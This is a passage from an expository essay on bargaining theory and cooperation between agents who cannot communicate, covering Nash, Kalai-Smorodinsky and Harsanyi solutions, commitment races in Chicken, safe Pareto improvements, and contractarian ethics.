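| Egalitarian | 4.29 | 4.29 | Second project with 71% probability, otherwise the third |
| Utilitarian | 11 | 0 | Back the first project |

The product of the gains can be interpreted in terms of risk. If you are holding out for the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and the stranger for the Nash deal, giving in would get you 6 instead of 7.01, a loss of 14 per cent. You would therefore rather give in than run a risk of more than 14 per cent that the talks collapse. The stranger would lose 20 per cent by giving in, and so can tolerate a bigger risk. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that whoever can tolerate less risk makes the next concession. In this case, that is you.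 John Harsanyi, another economist, later showed that such concessions lead to the Nash solution.

### The axioms behind Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

Nash started from four axioms and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. One axiom requires the deal to be Pareto-optimal. Another, symmetry, requires that parties in identical positions get the same.

The third is that the units of utility must not matter. A utility function represents a person's preferences, including preferences between lotteries, and it still represents them if you multiply every number by 10. If you do this to the stranger's payoffs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still choose the same project or lottery. But the utilitarian rule switches from your favourite project to the stranger's, whose total is now 50, compared with 46 for the second project and 11 for the first. The egalitarian rule now gives your favourite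 project a 76 per cent chance. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a common unit for different people's gains, and agents who have never met may have no way to choose one.

Under Nash's fourth condition, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, removing deals that a rule didn't pick shouldn't change which deal it picks. Suppose a new law forbids any deal that gives you more than 8. The Nash solution is still (6, 4). The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal of (7.01, 3.19) is still legal, but that rule now picks (6.18, 3.86), because the most you could get has fallen from 11 to 8. Not everyone will think Nash's rule is better here. If you regard your best options as bargaining chips, it is odd that losing them doesn't make your deal worse.

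Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with *monotonicity*, which roughly means that better options for one party should not leave that party worse off. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose your favourite project turns out to be worth 3 to the stranger. For any payoff you might get, the stranger can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from (6, 4) to (11, 3), so the stranger loses 1. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the stranger's payoff rises from 3.19 to 3.61.

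### A compromise with people you will never meet

Oesterheld (2017) had already considered how the distant agents in Treutlein's model might help one another, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live in a world where little of it remains. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. A distant art lover may live in a world with plenty of both art and suffering. If the two reason alike, each can treat her own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too.

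It is harder to say how much each should help when their situations differ. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. They can send each other cake but can't send messages. Even if the other players think exactly as you do, none of them faces your decision. If you send someone a slice of strawberry, it is therefore unclear which of their choices would match yours, and so how much vanilla you should expect back.

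Oesterheld therefore suggested that the agents adopt a compromise utility function, which each would maximize in their own region. He required only that if everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that the compromise must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Oesterheld thought all the agents should use the same impartial weights, though he had no formal proof that other weights would waste possible gains.

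Treutlein proves that the weights must at least be the same for everyone. The proof applies to agents whose options vary smoothly and who value the universe by adding up what happens in each region. For example, suppose you and a stranger each control a region, and each of you can produce *a* units of what you value and *b* units of what the stranger values, as long as *a*² + *b*² is at most 100.

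| Weights you each use | Your region produces | Stranger's region produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only your own values count | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 4 for your own values, 3 for the other's | 8, 6 | 6, 8 | 14, 14 |
| Equal weights | 7.07, 7.07 | 7.07, 7.07 | 14.14, 14.14 |

In the second row, you could make a small change in which you lose 3 for every 4 the stranger gains, and the stranger could do the same for you. If you both did, you would each lose 3 and gain 4. Such exchanges are possible until you both trade one set of values against the other at the same rate, which happens when you both use the same weights. The two sets of values need not get equal weight. If you both gave a weight of 4 to your values and 3 to the stranger's, the total would be (16, 12), and neither of you could do better without the other doing worse. The theorem implies that the agents should agree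 on weights, but it doesn't determine which ones.

The 2011 commenter with the Xbox example also argued that bargaining between two utility functions only sets the coefficients of their weighted sum. Someone replying under *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* agreed in theory but found this hard to apply. They thought it might be fair to split resources equally between the functions if the functions were largely independent and had diminishing returns. Another commenter, apparently the original one, replied that they didn't know which combination the bargaining would produce, and guessed that the answer was "Nash arbitration".

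The coefficients also determine less than the commenter implies. In the example with three projects, a weighted sum favours the second project if the stranger's utility counts for more than 1.25 but less than 6 times as much as yours. At exactly 1.25, the first two projects tie with each other and with every lottery between them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal is one of these lotteries, so no coefficients can single it out.

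Ties like this are dangerous for agents who act separately. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can each produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, and the Nash solution gives each player a total of 1. They could reach it if each produced (0.5, 0.5), or if one produced (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if one produces (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the second player gets −0.5, less than the 0 they would have had without a deal. Treutlein thinks such ties will be rare and that the even split could serve as a focal point when they occur.

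### Should everyone's utilities go on one scale?

One way to set the weights is to *normalize* the utility functions, which means rescaling them to be comparable in some respect. Range normalization gives everyone's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. Oesterheld objects that if a millionaire and a beggar with different goals compromised this way, the millionaire would spend half his fortune on the beggar's goals and get very little back. He would prefer a compromise from which everyone expects to gain equally, though he admits this condition needs a more exact definition. He sees promise in variance normalization, which makes everyone's utilities equally spread out and, under certain assumptions, gives all parties equal voting power.

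Treutlein rejects variance normalization as well, because it can make someone worse off than having no compromise. He gives an example in which two players each have two options:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Without a compromise, both players choose A. Their utilities already have the same spread, so normalization doesn't change their relative scale. The cell with −1 and 3 has the highest total. Player 1 would lose 1 by joining this compromise, so has no reason to join it.

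This isn't a complete case against normalizing, because no deal in the example would have benefited both players. But normalization can also prevent a deal that would. In the example with three projects, suppose you could get 8 without the stranger, who would still get 0. Range normalization picks the second project, which scores 6/11 + 4/5, or about 1.35, while the others score 1 each. You would refuse, since it gives you only 6. The Nash solution is now a lottery worth 9.5 to you and 1.2 to the stranger, so you both gain.

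The Nash solution, by contrast, takes account of what each party can get without a deal. Treutlein therefore picks the deal first and works out the weights afterwards. In his main example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, while spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. At the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, so Bob spends most of his resources on Alice's goal. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85, so both do better than they would without a deal.

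### Why the Nash solution might stand out

If Alice and Bob cannot talk, each needs a reason to expect the other to use Nash's rule. Treutlein argues that agents who look for a rule with plausible axioms will expect similar agents to do the same and to find the same rule. He calls this argument informal and a judgment of what is psychologically plausible. He also proves that the Nash solution can be a dependency equilibrium, but this doesn't single it out, because many other outcomes can be dependency equilibria too.

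He thinks Nash's rule has several advantages over Kalai and Smorodinsky's. It has simpler axioms when there are more than two parties. One of these axioms, from the economist Terje Lensberg, is that if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, they should arrive at the same deal as before. Nash's rule also has more support from models of actual negotiation. In one model, two people take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small chance that the talks collapse. As this chance shrinks towards zero, the deal that rational players reach approaches the Nash solution.

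Treutlein also found that Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule. He admits that this may be partly because Nash was famous and published first. Human economists also read one another's papers, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a civilisation with no contact with Earth would discover. Treutlein replies that a rule as simple as maximizing the product of gains will probably be the first that many civilisations find. But adding the gains is at least as simple as multiplying them, so Nash's rule is more natural only for agents who have noticed that they lack a common unit for measuring their gains.

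Treutlein also favors Nash's rule because of how it treats shared goals. Suppose three agents have a surplus of 1 to divide between their goals, and two of them have the same goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives half of the surplus to each goal, while Nash's rule gives two-thirds to the shared one. Treutlein thinks Nash's rule is right here because it in effect gives each agent a third. That may be a good reason to prefer the rule, but it concerns how much people ought to count, not what distant agents are likely to think of.

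### Harsanyi's general solution and the value of threats

In 1963 Harsanyi published a solution that also covers bargaining among more than two parties. Each possible group gives its members a dividend, and a party's payoff is the sum of its dividends from every group it could belong to.

Ann and Ben can earn $60 together, or $90 with Cat's help. No other pair can earn anything, and neither can anyone alone. Ann and Ben first split the $60 they can earn without Cat, which gives them a dividend of $30 each. Cat's help brings in another $30, which the three split equally, so each gets $10 more. Ann and Ben therefore end up with $40 each, and Cat with $10. You get the same result if you pay each person what they add when they join the group, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join. This average is called the Shapley value.

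For two people, Harsanyi's solution reduces to Nash's. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in a LessWrong series on bargaining, sums up earlier results by describing the Nash solution, the Shapley value and a related rule for players who can pay each other as special cases of one another. A common currency also removes most of the conflict between the four rules. If the three projects paid in dollars, and a dollar were worth the same to you and the stranger, you could back the first project and share the $11. The utilitarian rule would allow any split, and the other three rules would give each of you $5.50.

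This rule rewards people for being able to do harm, although it covers so many situations that it might seem a natural focal point. In the version the post describes, everyone's payoff depends on imagined contests between two groups. Each group tries to make its total exceed the other's by as much as possible, so lowering the other group's total is as useful as raising its own.

Treutlein gives an example with two players who would each get 3 in the ordinary Nash equilibrium. The second player could also take an action that would leave her with 2 and the first player with −3. If this threat becomes the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives her 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the first player would get without bargaining. Agents who agree on Nash's rule may therefore reach different deals if only some of them think threats should set the disagreement point.

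### Bargaining in the imagination

The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater suggested in 2014 that people may use imaginary bargaining in ordinary games. In their theory of *virtual bargaining*, players ask themselves what they would all agree to if they could talk, and then do their part. Sugden's preferred version of team reasoning is similar, but Misyak and Chater add a way to work out the terms of the agreement, using the Nash solution as a first approximation. *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas 2016) discusses virtual bargaining in detail.

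Suppose two players get 6 and 3 if they both choose the first option, 3 and 6 if they both choose the second, 5 each if they both choose the third, and nothing if they don't match. The products of their payoffs are 18, 18 and 25, so virtual bargainers choose the third option. This seems the natural choice, although standard game theory doesn't favour it over the other two equilibria.

But the calculation assumes that the players would get nothing if their imaginary talks failed. Radzvilas objects that a game with several equilibria has no unique disagreement point. If the talks failed, the players would still have to play the game and might reach any of its equilibria. If the first player expected to get 6 without a deal, that player would refuse 5. The players can't work out what they would agree to unless they already know which equilibrium they would reach without an agreement, which was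 the original problem.

Radzvilas also points out that several deals may have the same product. The couple choosing between boxing and ballet have this problem, since both events have a product of 2. If they could both see the same coin toss, they could use it to choose an event, which would be worth 1.5 to each of them on average, for a product of 2.25. Without a shared coin toss, they need some other way to break the tie.

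### Is symmetry a prediction or a judgment of fairness?

An axiom may describe what other bargainers will find obvious or what they ought to accept, and sometimes it doesn't matter which. For example, if a deal isn't Pareto-optimal, at least one party could get more without the other getting less, so the parties have reason to look for a better one whether or not they care about fairness. Agents who can't compare units of utility may have to ignore them.

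It matters more for symmetry. If you drop this condition and keep Nash's others, you get a family of rules that maximize the product of the parties' gains, each raised to its own exponent. If your exponent is twice the stranger's, the three projects lead to a deal of (7.33, 2.93). There are infinitely many such rules, and equal exponents stand out among them, much as 1 stands out among the positive numbers. Someone who only wanted to match could choose equal exponents for this reason, without thinking that both parties deserve equal treatment.

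Nash wrote in 1950 that symmetry expressed equality of bargaining skill, which is an assumption about the bargainers. Schelling argued in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* that symmetry is just one of the details that can help players coordinate, and should not be part of the definition of rational play.

A symmetric rule can be unfair. Treutlein describes three players who would get 3 each if they ignored one another. The first two can get 5 each by cooperating, while the third can do very little for them. The symmetric Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, even though the third uses all its resources for its own goal. Treutlein suggests that fairness should depend partly on what each player contributes, a factor the symmetry condition leaves out.

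You can tell which kind of reason you have by imagining that most distant agents turn out to use unequal exponents. If you chose equal ones only to match the other agents, you should switch. If you chose them because you think everyone's goals matter equally, you may still think the agents who disagree with you are wrong.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran experiments that show which details real bargainers use. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets between them. Each could win only their own prize, and their share of the tickets was their chance of winning it. If they failed to agree in time, neither got anything.

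This design makes utility easy to measure. Each person either wins their prize or doesn't, so you can give winning a utility of 1 and not winning 0. A person's expected utility is then their share of the tickets, however they feel about risk. The possible deals are symmetric between the two people, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality imply 50 tickets each. The sizes of the prizes should make no difference, because a bigger prize only changes the units.

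In 1979 Roth and Michael Malouf reported results for prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. When people knew only their own prize, they nearly always agreed to split the tickets equally. When they knew both, their agreements moved towards giving the person with the smaller prize 75 tickets, which would make their expected winnings equal.

Roth and Keith Murnighan then used prizes of $20 and $5, and varied who knew both prizes. If the person with the $5 prize knew both, agreements clustered around two points. The first was 50 tickets each, worth an average of $10 to the person with the $20 prize and $2.50 to the person with the $5 prize. The second was 20 tickets for the $20 prize and 80 for the $5 prize, worth an average of $4 to each person. If only the person with the $20 prize knew both, agreements stayed close to an equal split of the tickets. People who knew they had the larger prize did not usually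 volunteer to give up tickets, so concern for each other's winnings can't fully explain the results. Knowing both prizes mattered mainly when it gave the person with the $5 prize an argument for more tickets.

Some comparisons did not work as arguments. In a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, the prizes were chips worth different amounts of money to each player. Players who knew how many chips were in both prizes, but not what the other person's chips were worth, could have argued for equal expected numbers of chips. They mostly split the tickets equally instead, as did players who knew only their own prize. Players who knew what both prizes were worth in money moved towards equal expected winnings.

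These results count against the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as much as against Nash's, since both predict an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are. The bargainers compared amounts of money, which everyone in the laboratory used but neither rule takes into account. Distant agents know little about one another, so they may be more like the people who knew only their own prize and usually split the tickets equally. But the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give that split when utility is measured in tickets, so the experiments do not show which rule people would use when the three give different answers.

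## What happens when agents do not share a focal point

You and the stranger may both want a fair deal over the three projects but write different bargaining rules into your programs, such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the Nash rule. If each program rejects the other's deal, you both get 0, although either deal would have been better for both of you.

Correlated reasoning helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the players would rather both cooperate than both defect, and they only need a way to do so. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this a collective action problem in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). You and the stranger instead have a bargaining problem, in which several outcomes are Pareto-optimal and each side prefers a different one. DiGiovanni argues that agents who can solve collective action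 problems may still fail at bargaining.

### Choosing without looking

Being updateless is an advantage against an opponent who reacts to what they see. In Chicken, if the other driver will swerve once they know that you never do, your best policy is never to swerve. But in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski argues that two updateless agents have no such advantage over each other. They are like people who must write down their decisions at the same moment without peeking, which is a bad way to coordinate.

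Ordinary players often choose at the same moment too, but they can draw on experience. An updateless traveller could adopt the policy "go to whichever station turns out to be busier", but would have to judge it by what they expected of other travellers before they knew anything about them.

Demski doubts that agents who set aside what they know will end up thinking alike, because each steps behind their own veil of ignorance and can't see anyone else's. Suppose that the couple choosing between boxing and ballet each pretend not to know which of them they are. If one sees a 60 per cent chance of being the person who prefers boxing, boxing is worth 1.6 to them and ballet 1.4. If the other puts the chance at 40 per cent, these values are reversed. One then goes to boxing and the other to ballet, even though both were impartial.

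Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve learning, either from repeated play or from imagining it. Demski finds a kind of learning even in programs that cooperate by searching for proofs, since you can read their reasoning as a series of imagined rounds in which each program cooperates until the other defects. But repetition changes the game by letting players punish defection, which makes steady cooperation an equilibrium in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Steady defection and many unequal arrangements are also equilibria, so the players still have to choose one.

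Demski thinks this problem is connected to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things you could work out just by thinking. If you have the stranger's source code, its response to yours is one of these things. An updateless agent that thinks longer may therefore learn the choice it meant not to react to. But if it stops thinking early, it has to choose a policy using crude beliefs. Demski notes that logical induction, which he considers the best theory of logical uncertainty so far, guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after little thought.

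An example from the discussion under his post shows how thinking more can hurt an agent. In it, you play Chicken against an agent that looks for proofs about what you will do and has enough computing power to simulate you. One participant in the discussion would drive straight, because the agent will discover this and swerve. To avoid being bullied, the agent would have to disregard what it had proved about you, and nobody knows how to design an agent that does this properly in general.

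Demski still thinks it is wise to be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. He suggests that agents might *learn* which possibilities to consider from behind the veil, which would make their veils more likely to match. He is unsure whether this would be enough for them to coordinate.

### Chicken and the race to commit

Here are the payoffs in Chicken again, with your own first:

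| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| You drive straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability *p*, swerving is worth 1 + *p* to you and driving straight is worth 3*p*, so driving straight is better if *p* is more than 1/2.

Now suppose you can throw your steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees you do it, they will swerve, and you will get 3. But they can do the same to you, so you each want to be first. This is called a *commitment race*, and if you both throw your wheels away before looking, you crash.

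You might try a more careful commitment, such as driving straight unless the other driver has already thrown their wheel away. But a driver who knows this about you has a good reason to throw theirs. To see the problem, compare two policies. A firm driver goes straight whatever happens. A responsive driver swerves for a firm one, and two responsive drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves:

| | Other is responsive | Other is firm |
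|---|---|---|
| You are responsive | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| You are firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same as before, so choosing a policy is another game of Chicken. Demski says two updateless agents in this position are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Their choice is more complicated than whether to swerve, and they have less time to make it.

Some people think updateless agents don't need to race to commit, since they can always do what a wiser version of their past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never thought of some impartial deal. But two such agents still have a reason not to let their demands depend on each other's, because doing so would weaken their bargaining positions.

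Suppose each driver thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will swerve. Driving straight is then worth 1.8 to each and swerving 1.6, so both drive straight and crash. Both would have been better off with any other outcome, but each made the best choice given what they believed. So rational agents can end up in conflict even when it is bad for everyone.

Drivers are more careful when a crash would be worse. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of -10, a driver should go straight only if they are more than 11/12 sure that the other will swerve. DiGiovanni also doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept fair ones. But he worries that some agents may be confident enough to risk making extreme demands.

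### Is your own fairness evidence about the stranger?

One popular answer to commitment races is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones, refusing more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. He grants for the sake of argument that everyone who wants a fair deal has the same deal in mind, so they already share a focal point. Even then, he argues, the policy would solve the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable agents adopted it, or if the others adjusted their demands to fit those of the agents who did.

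If you choose the Fair Policy, an exact copy of you will too. But your choice is much weaker evidence of what a stranger will do, even one who accepts the same decision theory. The two of you may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or simplify your calculations in different ways.

A weak connection between your choice and the stranger's may not be enough to make swerving better. Suppose the stranger swerves with probability 0.75 if you swerve and 0.65 if you drive straight. Swerving is then worth 1.75 to you and driving straight 1.95, so even an evidential decision theorist should drive straight. If the two probabilities average 0.7, swerving is better only when they differ by more than 0.2.

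DiGiovanni points out that the most effective way to bargain depends on who you will meet. Capable agents who all look for it may therefore not converge, even though they would converge on a correct way to multiply. An agent that has mostly dealt with pushovers will learn to ask for more than one that has dealt with stubborn opponents. A participant in the discussion of Demski's post similarly observed that if a game has several equilibria and players aim for different ones, no strategy is best against everybody.

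Assuming that the stranger will adjust to you is no safer. You decided not to let your demand depend on theirs because you didn't want them to exploit you, and they may have done the same for the same reason.

A commenter objected that you can have good reason to be fair without any logical link to your counterpart. You might have read their code and seen that they will reject a high demand, or learned that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni called both possibilities important, but replied that an agent committed to a high demand could equally argue that you should see its commitment and give in. He added that insisting on fairness with everyone is risky if you think some agents have made such commitments.

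The commenter is right that if experience shows most strangers insist on fair deals, an individual should probably offer one, just as the driver in the desert should slow down. But DiGiovanni was disputing the stronger claim that agents powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would always avoid one by being fair, and experience of how most strangers behave can't establish that.

The commenter also thought the post was inconsistent. According to the post, causal decision theorists can commit in advance to whatever acts a non-causal theory would recommend, so the commenter asked why they would have trouble bargaining. DiGiovanni answered that such commitments benefit the agents who make them when other agents see them and respond. A commitment to fairness that nobody sees doesn't influence anyone, like the hidden guilt in the game of trust.

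In a footnote, he says he is not especially excited about finding symmetric bargaining solutions that would be more attractive focal points. He would rather work on what to do about agents that have reasons to reject *every* symmetric deal.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Agents who all want to be fair may still disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested a way for them to trade. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the deal the agent considers fair.

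In his example, two players can get 12 each by cooperating throughout a game, or 8 each by always defecting. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks you should get 11 and they should get 13. If you accepted their terms, other players would have a reason to claim the same idea of fairness. But you can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and them 11. It is better for both of you than 8, and they gain nothing by disagreeing, since they could have had 12. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalises the idea, gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

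Yudkowsky later proposed a version that uses chance. One player proposes how to divide 12 units, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose you think 6:6 is fair. You accept anything at least that good for you, and you accept worse offers just rarely enough that the proposer can't profit from making them:

| Proposer's share : yours | Chance that you accept | Proposer expects | You expect |
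|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | Certain | 6 | 6 |
| 7:5 | Just under 6/7 | Just under 6 | About 4.29 |
| 8:4 | Just under 6/8 | Just under 6 | About 3 |
| 11:1 | Just under 6/11 | Just under 6 | About 0.55 |

If you had rejected every unfair offer, you would have got nothing in the last three rows. With this rule you usually get something, and the proposer still has no reason to be greedy.

Suppose the stranger sincerely believes that they should get 7 and you should get 5, and you both follow the rule. If the stranger proposes 7:5, you accept with probability about 6/7. If you propose 6:6, the stranger thinks you are taking 6 when you deserve only 5, so they accept with probability about 5/6.

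| | You expect | Stranger expects | Expected loss out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger proposes 7:5 | 4.29 | 6 | 1.71 |
| You propose 6:6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

You disagree about who should have one unit, and you lose nearly two as a result. If you each thought you deserved 7, you would accept each other's offers only 5/7 of the time and lose an average of 3.43. Nobody in these examples is trying to cheat, but the rule has to treat honest and greedy claims alike because a greedy player could pretend to be honest.

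Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Each side gets what the *other* considers fair for it. You would get 5 and the stranger 6, which wastes only one unit, and neither of you does worse than in either row of the table. But under this method, claiming more for yourself doesn't reduce your share. If the stranger claimed that 11:1 was fair, they would still get 6, while you would get 1. A commenter called agents who would do this without gaining anything "pirates", and preferred Yudkowsky's rule because even a tiny penalty deters them.

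Yudkowsky's rule affects only proposers who can predict that you will follow it. A stranger who committed to 8:4 without considering your policy will still propose 8:4. The rule also requires you to know what each outcome is worth to the other side, and to already have an idea of fairness. Yudkowsky calls this idea "magical" because he is asking what to do once you have it.

### Programs with a fallback

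Programs that can read each other's code can try for a joint policy and keep something in reserve in case their standards differ. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers:

| | Other picks slot 1 | Other picks slot 2 | Other picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
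| You pick slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| You pick slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| You pick slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen. A *renegotiation program* starts with a default strategy, such as insisting on that slot, and predicts the result if both sides follow their defaults. If the result is wasteful, the program names a better outcome. If both programs name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. Here they could both name slot 3, which gives each employer 1 instead of 0.

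A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. In his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni emphasises that the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Suppose two countries are about to fight over land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the war would cost each of them 20, so each expects 30 from fighting. If they toss a coin for the land instead, each expects 50. Neither has given up its claim or admitted that the other's is reasonable.

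Another example is a *surrogate goal*. Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a blackmailer might threaten to burn down your house. You hand your affairs to an agent who cares about a worthless statue very slightly more than about the house, and who gives in to threats as often as you would have. The blackmailer now does better to threaten the statue. If your agent refuses to pay and the blackmailer smashes the statue, you lose nothing you care about.

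Agents might disagree about which improvement to make, which would give them a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. They argue that under certain assumptions no player loses by making the set large enough to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each player's minimum is the least they could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

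The minimum is 1 each in both the scheduling game and Chicken. In Chicken, this is because each driver's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is to be the only one who swerves. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of -10, the minimum is much better than crashing. But when two people divide 12 units, the minimum is 0, which is no better than having no deal, because giving everything to one person is Pareto-optimal. So the guarantee prevents outcomes that are worse than giving in completely, but it doesn't help people who merely lose a good deal because they disagree about fairness.

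Focal points may have a role here after all. If the two sets overlap in several places, the programs need a common rule for choosing an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players won't mind which rule they use, since each can change their own set to make up for it. The players only have to pick the same one, as in Schelling's puzzles.

A fallback can also make people bolder. Suppose that drivers in Chicken know they will get 1 each instead of crashing. If *p* is the probability that the other driver swerves, driving straight is now worth 1 + 2*p* and swerving is still worth 1 + *p*, so driving straight is never worse. Two drivers who would both have swerved and got 2 each may now both drive straight and get 1. That is better than the crash they would have had without the fallback, but the fallback is also why they both drove straight.

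DiGiovanni raised this problem in 2023 for a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which both sides make gradual concessions until they meet. If you expect the other side to back down anyway, you may refuse to take part, because they might demand more once they know the procedure will prevent the worst outcome. They could promise to make the same demands whether or not you take part, a condition DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*. But to trust the promise, you need to know what they would have demanded if you had refused.

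The guarantee of a minimum is still being worked out. It depends on each player believing that the other won't punish them for offering a fallback. In 2026, DiGiovanni acknowledged that the published algorithm needs reworking because its offer is unconditional, which invites the other side to bargain harder. He thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements based on promises that others can check only afterwards. They show that determining whether such an improvement exists can be done efficiently in some cases but is computationally hard in others.

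These methods are not much help to Newsome's distant reasoners, who would have to guess the fallback as well as the deal.

### Strategic, epistemic or moral?

When a stranger asks for 7 units out of 12, you may not know what you disagree about. They might agree that 6:6 is fair but hope to get more. In that case the disagreement is strategic, and Yudkowsky's rule handles it well if they know you follow it, because asking for 7 no longer gives them an advantage.

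The other agent might instead have no opinion about fairness but believe that most people accept 7:5. If you believe that most people reject it, your disagreement is epistemic, and a record of past offers could settle it. Until such a record exists, you can have different priors without either of you being mistaken. The right answer also depends partly on what people expect, because if everyone came to believe that others would insist on 7:5, they might start accepting it, and it would become true that most people accept it. A record is also useful only to agents who are willing to consult it, and an updateless agent may ignore it if being known to use it would weaken its position.

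Or the stranger might have done seven-twelfths of the work and believe that people should be rewarded for their effort, while you think the shares should be equal because neither of you could have produced anything alone. This is a moral disagreement, and you could still have it if you agreed about who did what and what everyone else would accept. The rule lets you trade despite the disagreement, with an average loss of 1.71 or 2 units, but it doesn't show which of you is right.

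In the discussion of the 2013 post, one participant warned that agents who adapt their idea of fairness to other people's are easy to exploit. Another replied that this is true only of some ways of adapting. For example, you could let the stranger persuade you that effort deserves a reward, but refuse to change your mind merely because you lose a lot when people keep rejecting your offers. If everyone gave in to such losses, the most stubborn bargainers would decide what counted as fair.

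## Deriving moral rules from rational bargaining

Some philosophers have hoped that bargaining could settle what is fair, as long as the bargainers are rational and don't merely wear each other down. If they are right, Sawin was wrong to separate ethics from game theory, because you could discover at least some moral rules by working out what such bargainers would accept.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In a lecture in Cambridge in 1954, he imagined two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who are free to practise music only at the same hour each evening. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and the wall between them is thin. These are their payoffs, with Luke's first:

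| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone. Luke can't bear it when they both play, but Matthew prefers even that to silence. Braithwaite advised them to take turns, with 17 evenings for Luke to every 26 for Matthew. Matthew gets more because he would suffer less if they failed to agree and both played every night. Nash's rule, with the same disagreement point, gives Luke only one evening in 14. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that a share based on such a "threat advantage" is not fair.

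### Moral principles for people who know who they are

Braithwaite was advising people who wanted a fair division, whereas David Gauthier wanted to show that even people with no interest in fairness have reason to follow moral rules. Kavka writes in *Rationality Triumphant* that Gauthier has the most ambitious aims of any major contractarian (a philosopher who bases morality on what people would agree to).

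Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, starts by assuming that each person's reasons depend on what that person values. He lived in Pittsburgh, so he had a reason to prefer that a nuclear waste dump be in the Antarctic rather than in the surrounding county, because he would be safer. An older view, which he associates with the philosopher G. E. Moore, implies that his safety gives everybody a reason to prefer that site. Gauthier assumes only that other people have similar reasons to care about their own safety.

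Such people do well as long as nothing around them reacts to their choices. In a perfectly competitive market, for example, each buyer and seller takes prices as given, and Gauthier later called this market a "morally free zone". Problems arise when people have to adapt to one another, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Gauthier thinks morality is needed in these situations.

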